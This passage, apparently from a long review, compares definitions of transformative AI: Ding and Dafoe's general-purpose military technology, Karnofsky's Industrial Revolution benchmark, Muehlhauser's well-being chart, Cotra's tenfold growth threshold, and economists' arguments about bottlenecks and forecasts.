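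Despite these successes, the Russian army was not electrified. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Russian signallers lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans knew the Russians' marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the war cut off the imports, Russian factories couldn't replace them.

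A state can obtain one weapon by concentrating money and talent on it, as Russia did with mines. But electrification needed electricians, spare parts and suppliers for dozens of uses at once, and only a large civilian industry could provide them. That industry also competed with the military for electricians. Fiske complained that officers and sailors who became skilled in electricity tended to leave the US Navy for universities and private companies.

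Ding and Dafoe use submarines to rule out the explanation that Russia failed only because it was generally poorer than Britain, with no special role for the electrical industry. Before the war Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines, including classes equal to the best foreign ones, so its backwardness did not limit it equally in every field.

The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Tannenberg was a failure of the army, while the submarines belonged to the navy, so a difference between the two services could account for part of the contrast. The navy had trouble with electrification too, and relied on German wireless sets in its war with Japan. Russian submarines also depended to some extent on the electrical industry, since their engines came partly from Germany. Ding and Dafoe call the study a first step and warn against generalising from one case.

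### Ding's argument about the rise of great powers

Ding later extended the argument from armies to whole economies in two 2024 works, the article *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* and the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest, whoever invented it. The usual view is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few important new industries.

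*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a book review roundtable (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), summarises Ding's historical cases. In the first Industrial Revolution, Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers, and trade associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped mechanisation spread. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemical science, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through more of its industries. Japan is the test case because it did not overtake the United States, although the usual view implies that it should have, given its dominance of consumer electronics by the 1980s. Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. He applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that the United States is better placed than China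 because it can supply more sectors with people trained to use the technology.

Drezner's main objection in the roundtable is that the theory works only in hindsight. A government that wants to act on it must know which new technology will prove general-purpose, and Ding offers no way to tell in advance. Drezner had a stake in the dispute because Ding and Dafoe had attacked his own view, but his objection has force. It matters less for AI than for most new technologies, because the studies of job advertisements, tasks and early uses already suggest that AI is general-purpose.

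In the same roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a related criticism that is harder to answer. They ask for a clearer account, stated before the outcome is known, of which training systems and institutions spread a technology well. Otherwise an analyst can look at any country that succeeded, find something distinctive about its universities and call that the cause. They also say Ding gives too little attention to governments that deliberately block a technology, and to countries' dependence on foreign suppliers. Both could matter for AI, because even a country with excellent engineers can't spread a technology if its government forbids it or its foreign suppliers withhold it.

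Ding's argument also shows the difference between effectiveness and power. If every army used AI equally well, they might all become more effective while the balance of power between them stayed the same.

### Superintelligence, ecology and general-purpose technology

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe compared three ways of thinking about advanced AI, each of which leads an analyst to watch different things.

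The *superintelligence perspective* focuses on one or a few machines far more capable than any human. Analysts who adopt it worry about whether people can control such a machine, whether rival developers will neglect safety in a race to build it, and who would govern it afterwards. This perspective is most useful if progress is sudden, and it directs attention to the few laboratories most likely to make the breakthrough.

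The *ecology perspective* describes a world of many different AI systems, some like independent agents and others more like services or companies. Together, or in combination with people, they could exceed human abilities at important tasks even if no single system is superintelligent. People could gradually lose their place in the economy with no identifiable moment when machines took over. Analysts using this perspective therefore watch how the systems compete and what they displace.

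The *general-purpose technology perspective* includes ordinary AI, such as software that interprets satellite images or data from underwater sensors. If such software made a country's nuclear forces easier to find, that country might fear a surprise attack and become more willing to strike first. This could happen without anyone building a rogue machine or intending a war. Dafoe compares this with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, fast armoured warfare and climate change, though no one person was to blame. The remedies are therefore broad, such as treaties, military doctrine and social policy.

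Dafoe treats the three as compatible. Ordinary AI could change world politics before a superintelligence appeared, and an analyst who looked only for superintelligence might miss the earlier change in nuclear risk. *AI Governance*, his later handbook chapter, replaces this scheme with one in which AI is a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology, each roughly a special case of the one before. On this account, AI can follow a historical pattern similar to electricity's and still have properties that electricity lacked.

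### How gradual is the military change?

Ding and Dafoe estimated that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They counted about 40 years from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, when researchers showed how much large neural networks could learn from data. That is about the time between the practical dynamo of 1871 and the partly electrified British fleet of 1914. But electricity spread across most military uses only during the Second World War, about 70 years after that dynamo. The same interval would put AI's military transformation in the 2080s.

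On this timetable, 2026 corresponds roughly to 1885. The British navy already had electric firing by then and several armies had searchlights, but Hertz had not yet demonstrated radio waves. Ding and Dafoe would therefore expect early military uses of AI at this stage, even striking ones. Rapid improvement in AI models is also consistent with their view, since they warn against confusing progress in a technology with its adoption by armed forces. Better evidence would be how many branches of a military use AI as standard equipment, and whether they have changed their training and command structures to suit it.

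Such evidence is too early to confirm or refute a date in the 2050s, but there are reasons to doubt that AI will follow electricity's timetable. Ding and Dafoe mention research suggesting that each new general-purpose technology has raised productivity faster than the last. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe expects AI to bring political and economic change faster than most of its predecessors did. In the 2025 roundtable, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems could do the engineering needed to adapt them to each military task, a country in Russia's position would no longer need a large skilled workforce to catch up.

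A fast change would be a problem for Ding and Dafoe's definition as well as for the forecast, because they made slowness part of what counts as a general-purpose military transformation. If AI remade the world's armed forces by 2035, it would be a strategic general-purpose technology in Leung's sense, but the change would arguably be too quick to meet Ding and Dafoe's definition. But automated engineering would not remove every cause of delay. The American captains who resisted radio had the equipment but objected to losing authority, and officers may object to a machine that takes over some of their decisions for the same reason.

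## Transformative AI as a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution

The original definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. It requires one of the largest changes in human history but sets no pace, whereas Ding and Dafoe's definition includes a slow pace and leaves the size of the change open.

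### Why a grant-maker wanted the term

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main priorities. Its staff compared causes partly by how many people each affects and how deeply. They also accepted that many grants would fail for the sake of a few very large successes, an approach they called "hits-based giving". They therefore wanted to know the most extreme effect a cause could have, even if it was unlikely.

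The extreme cases they had discussed in American policy were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought AI might belong in a higher class. His test was to list the most significant developments in history and ask whether anything in a given field could compare. He expected that nothing in most fields could. His list began with the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution, and he thought AI could cause a change as large as either.

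Defining AI by the size of this change let him set aside questions that didn't affect the grants, such as whether a machine could have feelings. It also let him compare AI with other potentially transformative developments, including cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing. Pandemics were the main one he considered much more likely than transformative AI over the next twenty years. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, but admitted that such developments are nearly impossible to forecast. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post from the same year, uses the same judgement to argue for funding the field.

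### Karnofsky's two definitions

Under Definition 1, which Karnofsky called rough and conceptual, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed version. AI meets Definition 2 if it satisfies at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
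- AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The science condition requires that AI be able to do scientific work alone, though Karnofsky thought human scientists might still take part and even speed it up. He set this requirement because it clearly separated the systems he had in mind from the research tools of 2016. The science condition would apply if AI invented a cheap fusion reactor that changed the world. If a government changed the world by using AI to watch all its citizens, the condition on AI-centred technology would apply instead.

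The jobs condition is the easiest to measure, although the result can depend on whether one counts jobs or wages. In a world with only 30 office workers earning 10 units each and 70 manual workers earning 2 units each, software that could do only the office work would cover 30 percent of the jobs but 68 percent of the wages, so it would qualify on wages. Robots that could do only the manual work would cover 70 percent of the jobs and 32 percent of the wages, so they would qualify on jobs. The fixed date matters because people tend to move into new kinds of work when machines take over the old ones. A test based on each year's current jobs might therefore never be met, however much machines could do.

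Karnofsky conceded that Definition 2 was still far from precise. Its jobs condition does not depend on a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, but its conditions on science and AI-centred technology both do, so they leave the same uncertainty as Definition 1 about what counts as a comparable transition.

### Where the two definitions disagree

Karnofsky thought AI that met Definition 2 would quite probably also meet Definition 1, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. Suppose machines could do most of the jobs of 2016 as cheaply as people, but governments banned employers from replacing their staff. The machines would still meet Definition 2, because its jobs condition requires only the ability to do the work. If the ban held and nothing else changed, they would not meet Definition 1, because there would be no transition.

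AI could also meet Definition 1 without meeting Definition 2. Suppose AI helped chemists and engineers work several times faster but couldn't run a research programme alone, and within a generation they developed new energy sources and materials that changed the world as much as coal and steam did. AI would arguably have precipitated this transition, as Definition 1 requires. It could still fail Definition 2 because it couldn't do all of a scientist's work or most of the jobs of 2016, and historians would name the new energy sources as the main driver.

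Karnofsky used Definition 2 for his predictions, so his forecast would be correct if a machine able to do most of the jobs of 2016 existed by 2036, even if few employers had bought it.

### Broader than superintelligence or AGI

Karnofsky compared his term with superintelligence, AGI and a weaker version of high-level machine intelligence, which requires AI only to match a typical person in most professions.

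All three require broad ability. Karnofsky wanted a term that also covered AI with a few exceptional abilities, as long as the effects were large enough, and he gave three examples:

- AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up science or technology as much as the Scientific Revolution or the Industrial Revolution did.
- AI that speeds up a few very important areas of science and is limited elsewhere.
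- AI that makes mass surveillance far more powerful by reducing the labour needed to interpret the data. He left open whether this would qualify, since it would depend on how events unfolded.

One reason for including such systems was that their risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. The other was that including them added many more ways to reach transformative AI, which he said was important to his forecast. There would be few ways if transformative AI had to copy most of what a human brain does.

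However, the broader term doesn't cover every case of the narrower ones. In a footnote on the Open Philanthropy site, Karnofsky notes that a superintelligence could fail Definition 2 if running it cost more than employing human workers. He considers this a minor discrepancy because computing usually becomes cheaper quickly.

### How large a change?

"Comparable to the Industrial Revolution" means little without some idea of how much that revolution changed. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a 2017 personal project by Open Philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser, charts six measures of human well-being and power from 1000 BC to AD 2000.

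| Measure | What it represents | Basis for the years before 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | A slowly rising line, from historians' view that it stayed between 25 and 30 years |
| GDP per person | Economic well-being | Estimates by the economist Brad DeLong |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | A smooth line near 100 percent; estimates begin in 1820 |
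| Energy captured per person per day, as food, fuel and materials | Power to get things done | Estimates by the historian Ian Morris for the leading regions of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Technological power | Morris's scores for the same regions |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | Zero; the dataset begins in 1800 |

Muehlhauser chose war-making capacity, an odd measure of well-being, because a society that can fly bombs around the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and because historians have unusually good records of war.

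All six lines are nearly flat for 2,800 years, then turn sharply for the better soon after 1800. Life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars (which adjust for price differences), stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800 and reached $6,539 in 2000. A rise from $90 to $200 over the whole earlier period would be average growth of 0.03 percent a year, compared with about 1.8 percent after 1800.

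Other major historical events had little lasting effect on life expectancy compared with industrialisation. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed almost 10 percent of the world's population, but life expectancy later returned to roughly its old level. He also cites an estimate that a complete cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, less than a tenth of the global gain since industrialisation.

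The early lines are flat partly by assumption. For life expectancy, poverty and democracy, Muehlhauser had little or no early data, so he filled in the historians' general view or a zero. The early income figures are estimates too, but even if they were doubled, income would still have risen sixteenfold. The choice of measures is a more serious limit. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, and gave up trying to chart slavery. His chart is good evidence of an enormous change in health, wealth and power, but it doesn't show how much happier people became.

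Two years later, in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) used the chart to correct a misunderstanding. He explained that most people who came across the definition took it to mean something much smaller. He thought one reason was the popular idea of a "fourth industrial revolution". People who use that phrase usually count steam, electricity and computers as the first three revolutions and expect AI to be part of the next. He read the chart as showing that the transition after the original Industrial Revolution was far larger than the second or third, so a fourth similar in size to those two would fall well short of transformative AI.

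Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI include AI that speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. The chart casts doubt on this example, because Muehlhauser names that revolution among the events that changed the six measures far less than industrialisation did. Such AI would meet the standard only if its discoveries went on to change ordinary life, and after the seventeenth century that took a long time.

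### Later restatements

Other researchers soon adopted Karnofsky's wording. According to *Transformative AI*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki for AI safety researchers, the Center for the Governance of AI reused it in 2018. Some researchers began to use the term "transformative AI" for much smaller changes.

Karnofsky loosened the wording in 2021. His blog post *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future" and adds the emergence of humans to his list of earlier transformative events. The new version is easier to remember but harder to apply, since one could argue that the telephone or the internet brought people into a qualitatively different future. It also requires only that AI be powerful enough to cause the change.

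He made up for some of the vagueness by focusing on one kind of system, which he called PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA could do everything people now do to advance science and technology, either as a single system or as several working together. It closely resembles the science condition of 2016 but adds a mechanism that would make the change fast, because PASTA could copy itself and look for cheaper ways to make more copies, which would then do more research. Karnofsky again said that something narrower than AGI would be enough.

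Some writers on AI governance have widened the definition to include existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Under one such definition, AI is transformative if its effects on society's long-term course are extreme and practically irreversible, whether through industrial-scale disruption, existential risk, or both.

Karnofsky never required the transition to be good, so adding actual catastrophe to the definition changes less than it might seem. One of his two yardsticks, the arrival of farming, may well have made life worse for many people. Muehlhauser also allowed for transformative change for the worse, in the form of a "reverse industrial revolution" that returned human well-being to its pre-industrial level within a century or two. He found no precedent for this in recorded history. He guessed, admittedly arbitrarily,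 that a disaster would have to kill about 15 percent of the world's population before he would seriously worry about such a reversal, though he thought global authoritarian rule might cause one with far fewer deaths.

The word "potential" makes a bigger difference, because an AI system that could help someone design a catastrophic weapon might qualify for that danger alone, even if nobody ever built the weapon and the economy stayed the same. This helps people who want to prevent disasters, but it turns a definition of a historical change into a definition of a risk. Coefficient Giving still connects the two subjects, since its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* groups its early work under the heading "Risks from transformative AI".

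### Is the Industrial Revolution a good yardstick?

Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution happened, what caused it and how quickly it changed people's lives, which makes it an awkward benchmark for transformative AI.

The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760 to 1830 in Britain, but the worldwide measures that Muehlhauser studied mostly turned upward between 1800 and 1880. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, places the turning point at 1870. He cites the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill, who still held in 1871 that mechanical inventions had not yet begun to produce the great changes in human life that they could. University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* warns that historians can reach radically different interpretations depending on the dates they choose and on whether they take a global, national or regional view.

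The effects within Britain were uneven. LSE (2022) compared GDP per person in England between 1760 and 1850 with a broader index of welfare. GDP per person had risen slightly by 1800 but the index had not, and over the whole period the index improved about a fifth less than GDP. The Economic History Society's *British wellbeing 1780-1850* describes better health and higher incomes alternately raising well-being, until worsening health in the 1840s stopped the improvement. Anyone who judged the revolution by its first eighty years would have found a modest and mixed change.

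The causes of the Industrial Revolution are also unclear. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that it caused the upturn in his six measures, but says this is quite plausibly wrong. Historians seem to agree that several factors had to come together. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world, but no industrial revolution followed. If nobody knows what precipitated the Industrial Revolution, it will be hard to tell whether AI has precipitated a comparable transition.

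The measured effect of the Industrial Revolution on income depends on the period chosen. Worldwide GDP per person rose by roughly half between 1800 and 1850, from at most about 200 dollars to 300, and almost tenfold in the twentieth century. If the standard is the change during the Industrial Revolution itself, the twentieth century far exceeded it, and a critic could claim that computers already count as a comparable transition. Counting all the change since 1800 instead would include the gains from electricity, antibiotics and computers. Muehlhauser's claim that the first industrial revolution far outweighed the second and third would then depend on crediting the first with much of what the others contributed.

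The best reply is that the comparison needs only a rough size. Muehlhauser says he was trying to measure the size of the changes, without defending any particular account of their cause. The disputed dates hardly affect that size, since income rose nearly tenfold even between 1900 and 2000. A rough measure can still distinguish a 36-year gain in life expectancy from a three-year gain. That was enough for Karnofsky's purpose, because a grant-maker choosing between causes needs to know which could have effects this large and doesn't need an exact boundary.

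The reply is less convincing when people use the definition to decide whether transformative AI has arrived. Suppose incomes rose fivefold over a century in which AI, gene therapy and cheap solar power all spread. People could reasonably disagree about whether the change was large enough and whether AI had caused it, and the history of the Industrial Revolution would settle neither question. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI adds that close historical analogies can mislead, because AI may have effects that no earlier technology had.

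Definition 1 also doesn't specify how fast the transition must be. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so an AI transition could take just as long and still qualify, although most people who use the term have something much quicker in mind. In 2020, Open Philanthropy addressed this with a version of the definition based on a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

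## Transformative AI as a jump in economic growth

In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified Karnofsky's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now, if people used it wherever that was profitable. Her definition requires the change to be fast as well as large, so a transition as slow as the spread of farming would not qualify. Researchers in growth economics disagree about whether any technology could produce such a jump.

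### Three thresholds for growth

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra presented the tenfold speed-up as a more specific form of Karnofsky's idea. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of her estimates were still changing. Those estimates mostly concern how much computing power it would take to train such software, and the definition doesn't depend on them.

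In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), her colleague Tom Davidson studied whether growth that fast is possible. He notes that the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and he calls growth of 30 percent a year "explosive". At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years instead of every 23, and the world economy would repeat its roughly fortyfold growth since 1900 in about 14 years.

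The two thresholds differ slightly. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts Cotra's at roughly 20 to 30 percent growth a year. A tenfold speed-up depends on the starting rate, so if normal growth slowed to 2 percent, 20 percent would be enough. Davidson's threshold stays at 30 percent regardless of the starting rate. It also describes an economic event, which could in principle have causes other than AI.

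Economists have since proposed a lower threshold. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) list nine problems for economists to study, from growth and income distribution to human well-being. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, they count AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. They expect that AI could do this by making new goods and production methods possible, making mental work abundant, or creating new kinds of organisation. Because the threshold is a range rather than a single minimum, people could disagree about whether AI that raised productivity growth to four times its historical average would count as transformative.

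Productivity growth is only part of output growth, so comparing this threshold with the other two takes a short calculation. Let $g_A$ be the growth rate of total factor productivity, $g_L$ that of hours worked and $\alpha$ the share of income that goes to capital. If the stock of capital grows as fast as output, output grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha} + g_L$$

In the earlier example, productivity grew by 1 percent a year, hours grew by 1.5 percent, and capital received a third of income, which gives the familiar output growth of 3 percent. Tripling productivity growth raises output growth to 6 percent, and multiplying productivity growth by five raises output growth to 9 percent.

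| Case | Output growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth since 1900 | 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| Productivity growth three times normal | 6% | 12 years | 1.8 times |
| Productivity growth five times normal | 9% | 8 years | 2.4 times |
| Cotra, lower figure | 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| Cotra, upper figure, and Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

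Under these assumptions, an economy could meet the economists' definition of transformative AI while growing less than half as fast as Cotra's definition requires. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast of output for the 2030s and still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

### How automation could speed up growth

The argument that 30 percent growth is possible starts from history. According to the abstract of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but the growth of total world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000. For most of that time, more output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and the better technology that resulted raised output again. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, because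 extra output still paid for more machines but no longer led to a larger population.

In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes the same history in terms of which input was scarcest. Land was the bottleneck for most of history, and rulers treated people as disposable. The Industrial Revolution made labour the bottleneck instead. If machines can do human work, factories can produce labour, and people are no longer the scarce input.

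This alone could bring fast growth. Suppose a machine can do any job, including building more machines, and costs as much as it produces in two years. If the economy reinvests 60 percent of its output in such machines, their number grows by 30 percent a year (0.6 divided by 2), ignoring wear. Output grows at the same rate, even without further inventions.

If the machines also do research, growth can accelerate. Suppose each doubling of output pays for twice as many artificial researchers, and twice as many researchers double the growth rate. Starting from output $Y_0$ and growth rate $g_0$, output after $t$ years is

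$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - g_0 t}$$

With $g_0$ at 3 percent, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8 and the one after that about 4. Growth reaches 30 percent in year 30, when output is ten times its starting level. Just over three years later, the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so the formula must leave something out.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI's effects on growth and on the risk of extinction, accepts that infinite output is physically impossible but considers a strong acceleration possible. If AI did all the work, output could grow about as fast as the stock of computing power, or 20 to 30 percent a year by the study's estimate, which is close to Cotra's threshold. The study's definition of transformative AI is much stricter than Cotra's, requiring unaided machines to do every economically valuable task better than people. Full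 automation is therefore part of the definition, whereas Cotra treats it as one possible cause of faster growth.

The example of machines that build machines also shows a weakness in the productivity threshold. Output in that example grows by 30 percent only because the stock of machines does, so total factor productivity doesn't grow at all. The world economy would meet Cotra's threshold but not the one in the research agenda.

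Fast growth need not make workers richer. Korinek expects wages to rise until automation passes some level and then to fall suddenly. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a 2025 paper in which the economist Pascual Restrepo finds that pay may settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of income would then approach zero even if people keep some jobs. None of the three thresholds depends on who receives the output.

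### The bottleneck objection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that an economy's growth may depend on essential tasks that are hard to improve, however good it becomes at everything else. They built on William Baumol's observation that activities whose productivity hardly rises take up a growing share of spending.

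Imagine an economy with two tasks, A and B, which it needs in equal measure. AI can do A, and only people can do B. Output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{A} + \dfrac{0.5}{B}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ stand for how much of each task gets done. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI doubles A, output rises to 1.33. If AI multiplies A by ten, output rises to 1.82. Even with unlimited A, output only reaches 2, because the term $0.5/B$ doesn't shrink. Task A also loses its economic weight as it becomes cheap. Its share of spending falls from a half to about 9 percent once AI has multiplied it by ten, so further progress in A hardly matters.

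Cotra (2020) points out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1500, mainly farm work, with little or no lasting effect on the share of people who can find jobs. This automation changed the economy beyond recognition, but over centuries rather than the few years someone in 1500 might have expected.

Extending the two-task economy shows what share of tasks AI would have to cover. If automated tasks make up a share $w$ of the total and the rest never improves, output can rise at most to $1/(1-w)$ times its starting level, or 4 times if AI covers three quarters of the tasks and 10 times if it covers nine tenths. Ten years of 30 percent growth multiplies output by 13.8, which would require AI to cover about 93 percent. Covering half could still produce a short burst of growth. If A became practically free within 2.6 years,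 output would grow 30 percent a year until it had doubled, and then stop growing. A threshold stated only as an annual rate doesn't distinguish such a burst from a lasting change.

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang applied the argument to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why Transformative AI Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve*. They expected the remaining bottlenecks to include physical skills that are easy for people but hard for robots, unwritten know-how, and social obstacles such as regulation. They thought AI would have to overcome nearly all of these before growth could rise sharply, because a few slow tasks can hold back the whole economy.

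Benjamin Jones has since extended the argument to research. He had reviewed Davidson's report in 2021, calling it thought-provoking and balanced in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. In a 2025 paper that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, he argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and the time people take to adopt new things would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. He concludes that the number of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. The two-task economy gives the same result. Raising A from ten to infinity adds only a tenth to output, while extending automation from half of the tasks to three quarters doubles maximum output.

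### Ways around a bottleneck

The worked case assumes everybody stays in their old job. Suppose half the workforce did A and half did B before AI took over A. If the people who used to do A move to B, B doubles and the maximum rises from 2 to 4. High pay in the remaining human tasks would encourage them to move. AI tools might also make B more productive, which would raise the maximum further, but there would still be a maximum.

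A more fundamental reply is that the earlier formula makes it hard to replace one task with another. Suppose instead that output is $(0.5\sqrt{A} + 0.5\sqrt{B})^2$, so more of A can make up for a shortage of B. Multiplying A by 100 then raises output about thirtyfold, compared with less than a doubling under the earlier formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that when capital can replace labour this easily, an economy can grow indefinitely by adding capital, without further technical progress. Economists call inputs that can replace each other "substitutes" and inputs that need each other "complements".

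The history of farming suggests that broad categories of goods are complements, since no amount of cheap food replaces medical care. That history is less informative about tasks within an industry. A company that can't get enough human salespeople may redesign its product so that customers can buy it without a salesperson. Nobody knows how much of the economy firms could redesign this way, because firms have never had much reason to try.

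Both formulas also assume that AI can't do some task. If AI could do both A and B and multiplied each by ten, output would rise tenfold under either formula. Restrepo calls work "essential" if the economy can't keep growing without it, and "accessory" if it can. If machines could do all the essential work, people could go on performing music or advising friends for centuries without slowing growth. The disagreement is therefore largely about how close automation comes to being complete, and whether the remaining work is essential.

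Epoch AI, a research organisation, is more optimistic about growth than the bottleneck theorists. Its *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* takes widespread automation as its milestone, partly because automation could greatly speed up world growth according to simple economic models. Epoch's researchers published a fuller model, GATE, in 2025. Companies in this model spend money on computing power, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. In the model, this loop can be strong enough to produce very fast growth. But GATE assumes that enough computing power eventually automates the work, which Ramani and Wang would dispute for tasks that depend on touch, trust or legal permission.

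A narrower possibility is that AI automates only AI research. A January 2026 working paper by Davidson and others examines the conditions under which this would cause explosive growth, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes those conditions as demanding. Phillips and Korinek (2026) discuss the working paper on a podcast, *Will AI transform economic growth?*

A simplified case with a fixed stock of chips shows one such condition. In this case, $r$ is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done so far doubles. Once AI programs do the research, twice the efficiency means twice as much research per day. If $r$ is 2, each doubling of total research takes half as long as the one before, and progress explodes. If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down. Even an explosion would only improve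 software, and raising world output tenfold would still require overcoming bottlenecks in factories, hospitals and building sites.

Economic theory has not settled whether AI would cause such a jump in growth. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) surveyed the models and derived conditions under which automation permanently changes the growth rate. A 2026 paper by Charles Jones contrasts explosive growth with a future in which bottlenecks hold growth back. The models agree that automating half of all work would have a large effect but fall far short of Cotra's threshold, and that most of the gain comes when the last few tasks are automated.

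### What economists forecast

Economists who estimate the effect of AI over the next decade arrive at far smaller numbers. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who circulated it in 2024 and published it in 2025. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which collects such estimates, gives his result as a rise in total factor productivity of 0.53 or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

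Acemoglu built up his estimate from individual tasks. In this kind of calculation, the productivity gain for the whole economy is roughly the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. If AI cut costs by 13 percent in tasks that made up 5 percent of the economy, productivity would rise by about 0.65 percent.

The same reasoning explains why striking productivity gains in some workplaces don't guarantee a boom. *Machines of Mind*, an optimistic 2023 Brookings essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, cites one study in which call-centre workers became 14 percent more productive with AI and another in which programmers wrote code up to twice as fast. If call centres were 1 percent of the economy, their gain would add only 0.14 percent to national productivity.

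Other estimates are higher. Based on the history of general-purpose technologies, the economist Jonathan Haskel expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points to yearly growth worldwide. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from the AI company Anthropic, cites a 2023 estimate of about 1.5 points of yearly growth in labour productivity and several others of similar size. By the formula above, 1.5 points of labour productivity corresponds to about one point of total factor productivity, which would double its normal growth in the earlier example but still fall short of the threefold increase in the research agenda.

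Anthropic also describes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. Even if the whole gain came within four years, it would add only about 7 percentage points to yearly growth. This is far above ordinary forecasts and might well meet the economists' threshold, but it would not meet Cotra's.

Acemoglu's and Davidson's estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different kinds of AI. A calculation based on today's tasks and near-term savings can't capture AI that does research or builds its own successors. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* adds that published estimates tend to be conservative because they rely on historical data in which AI is counted as just another part of information technology. Davidson asked what would happen if AI could replace people generally. The organisers of the 2025 conference on transformative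 AI, whose papers Agrawal and colleagues introduce, similarly asked participants to suspend disbelief and assume millions of AI systems as capable as the world's best minds. Results based on that assumption don't show how likely it is to come true.

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated several of the inputs to Cotra's model, such as the future price of computing power. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that with these estimates, her model gave earlier dates for transformative AI than the forecasters gave when asked directly. The forecasters evidently doubted that affordable computing power would be enough. The tournament took place before the chatbot boom, so the dates themselves are mostly of historical interest.

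### Is output the wrong thing to watch?

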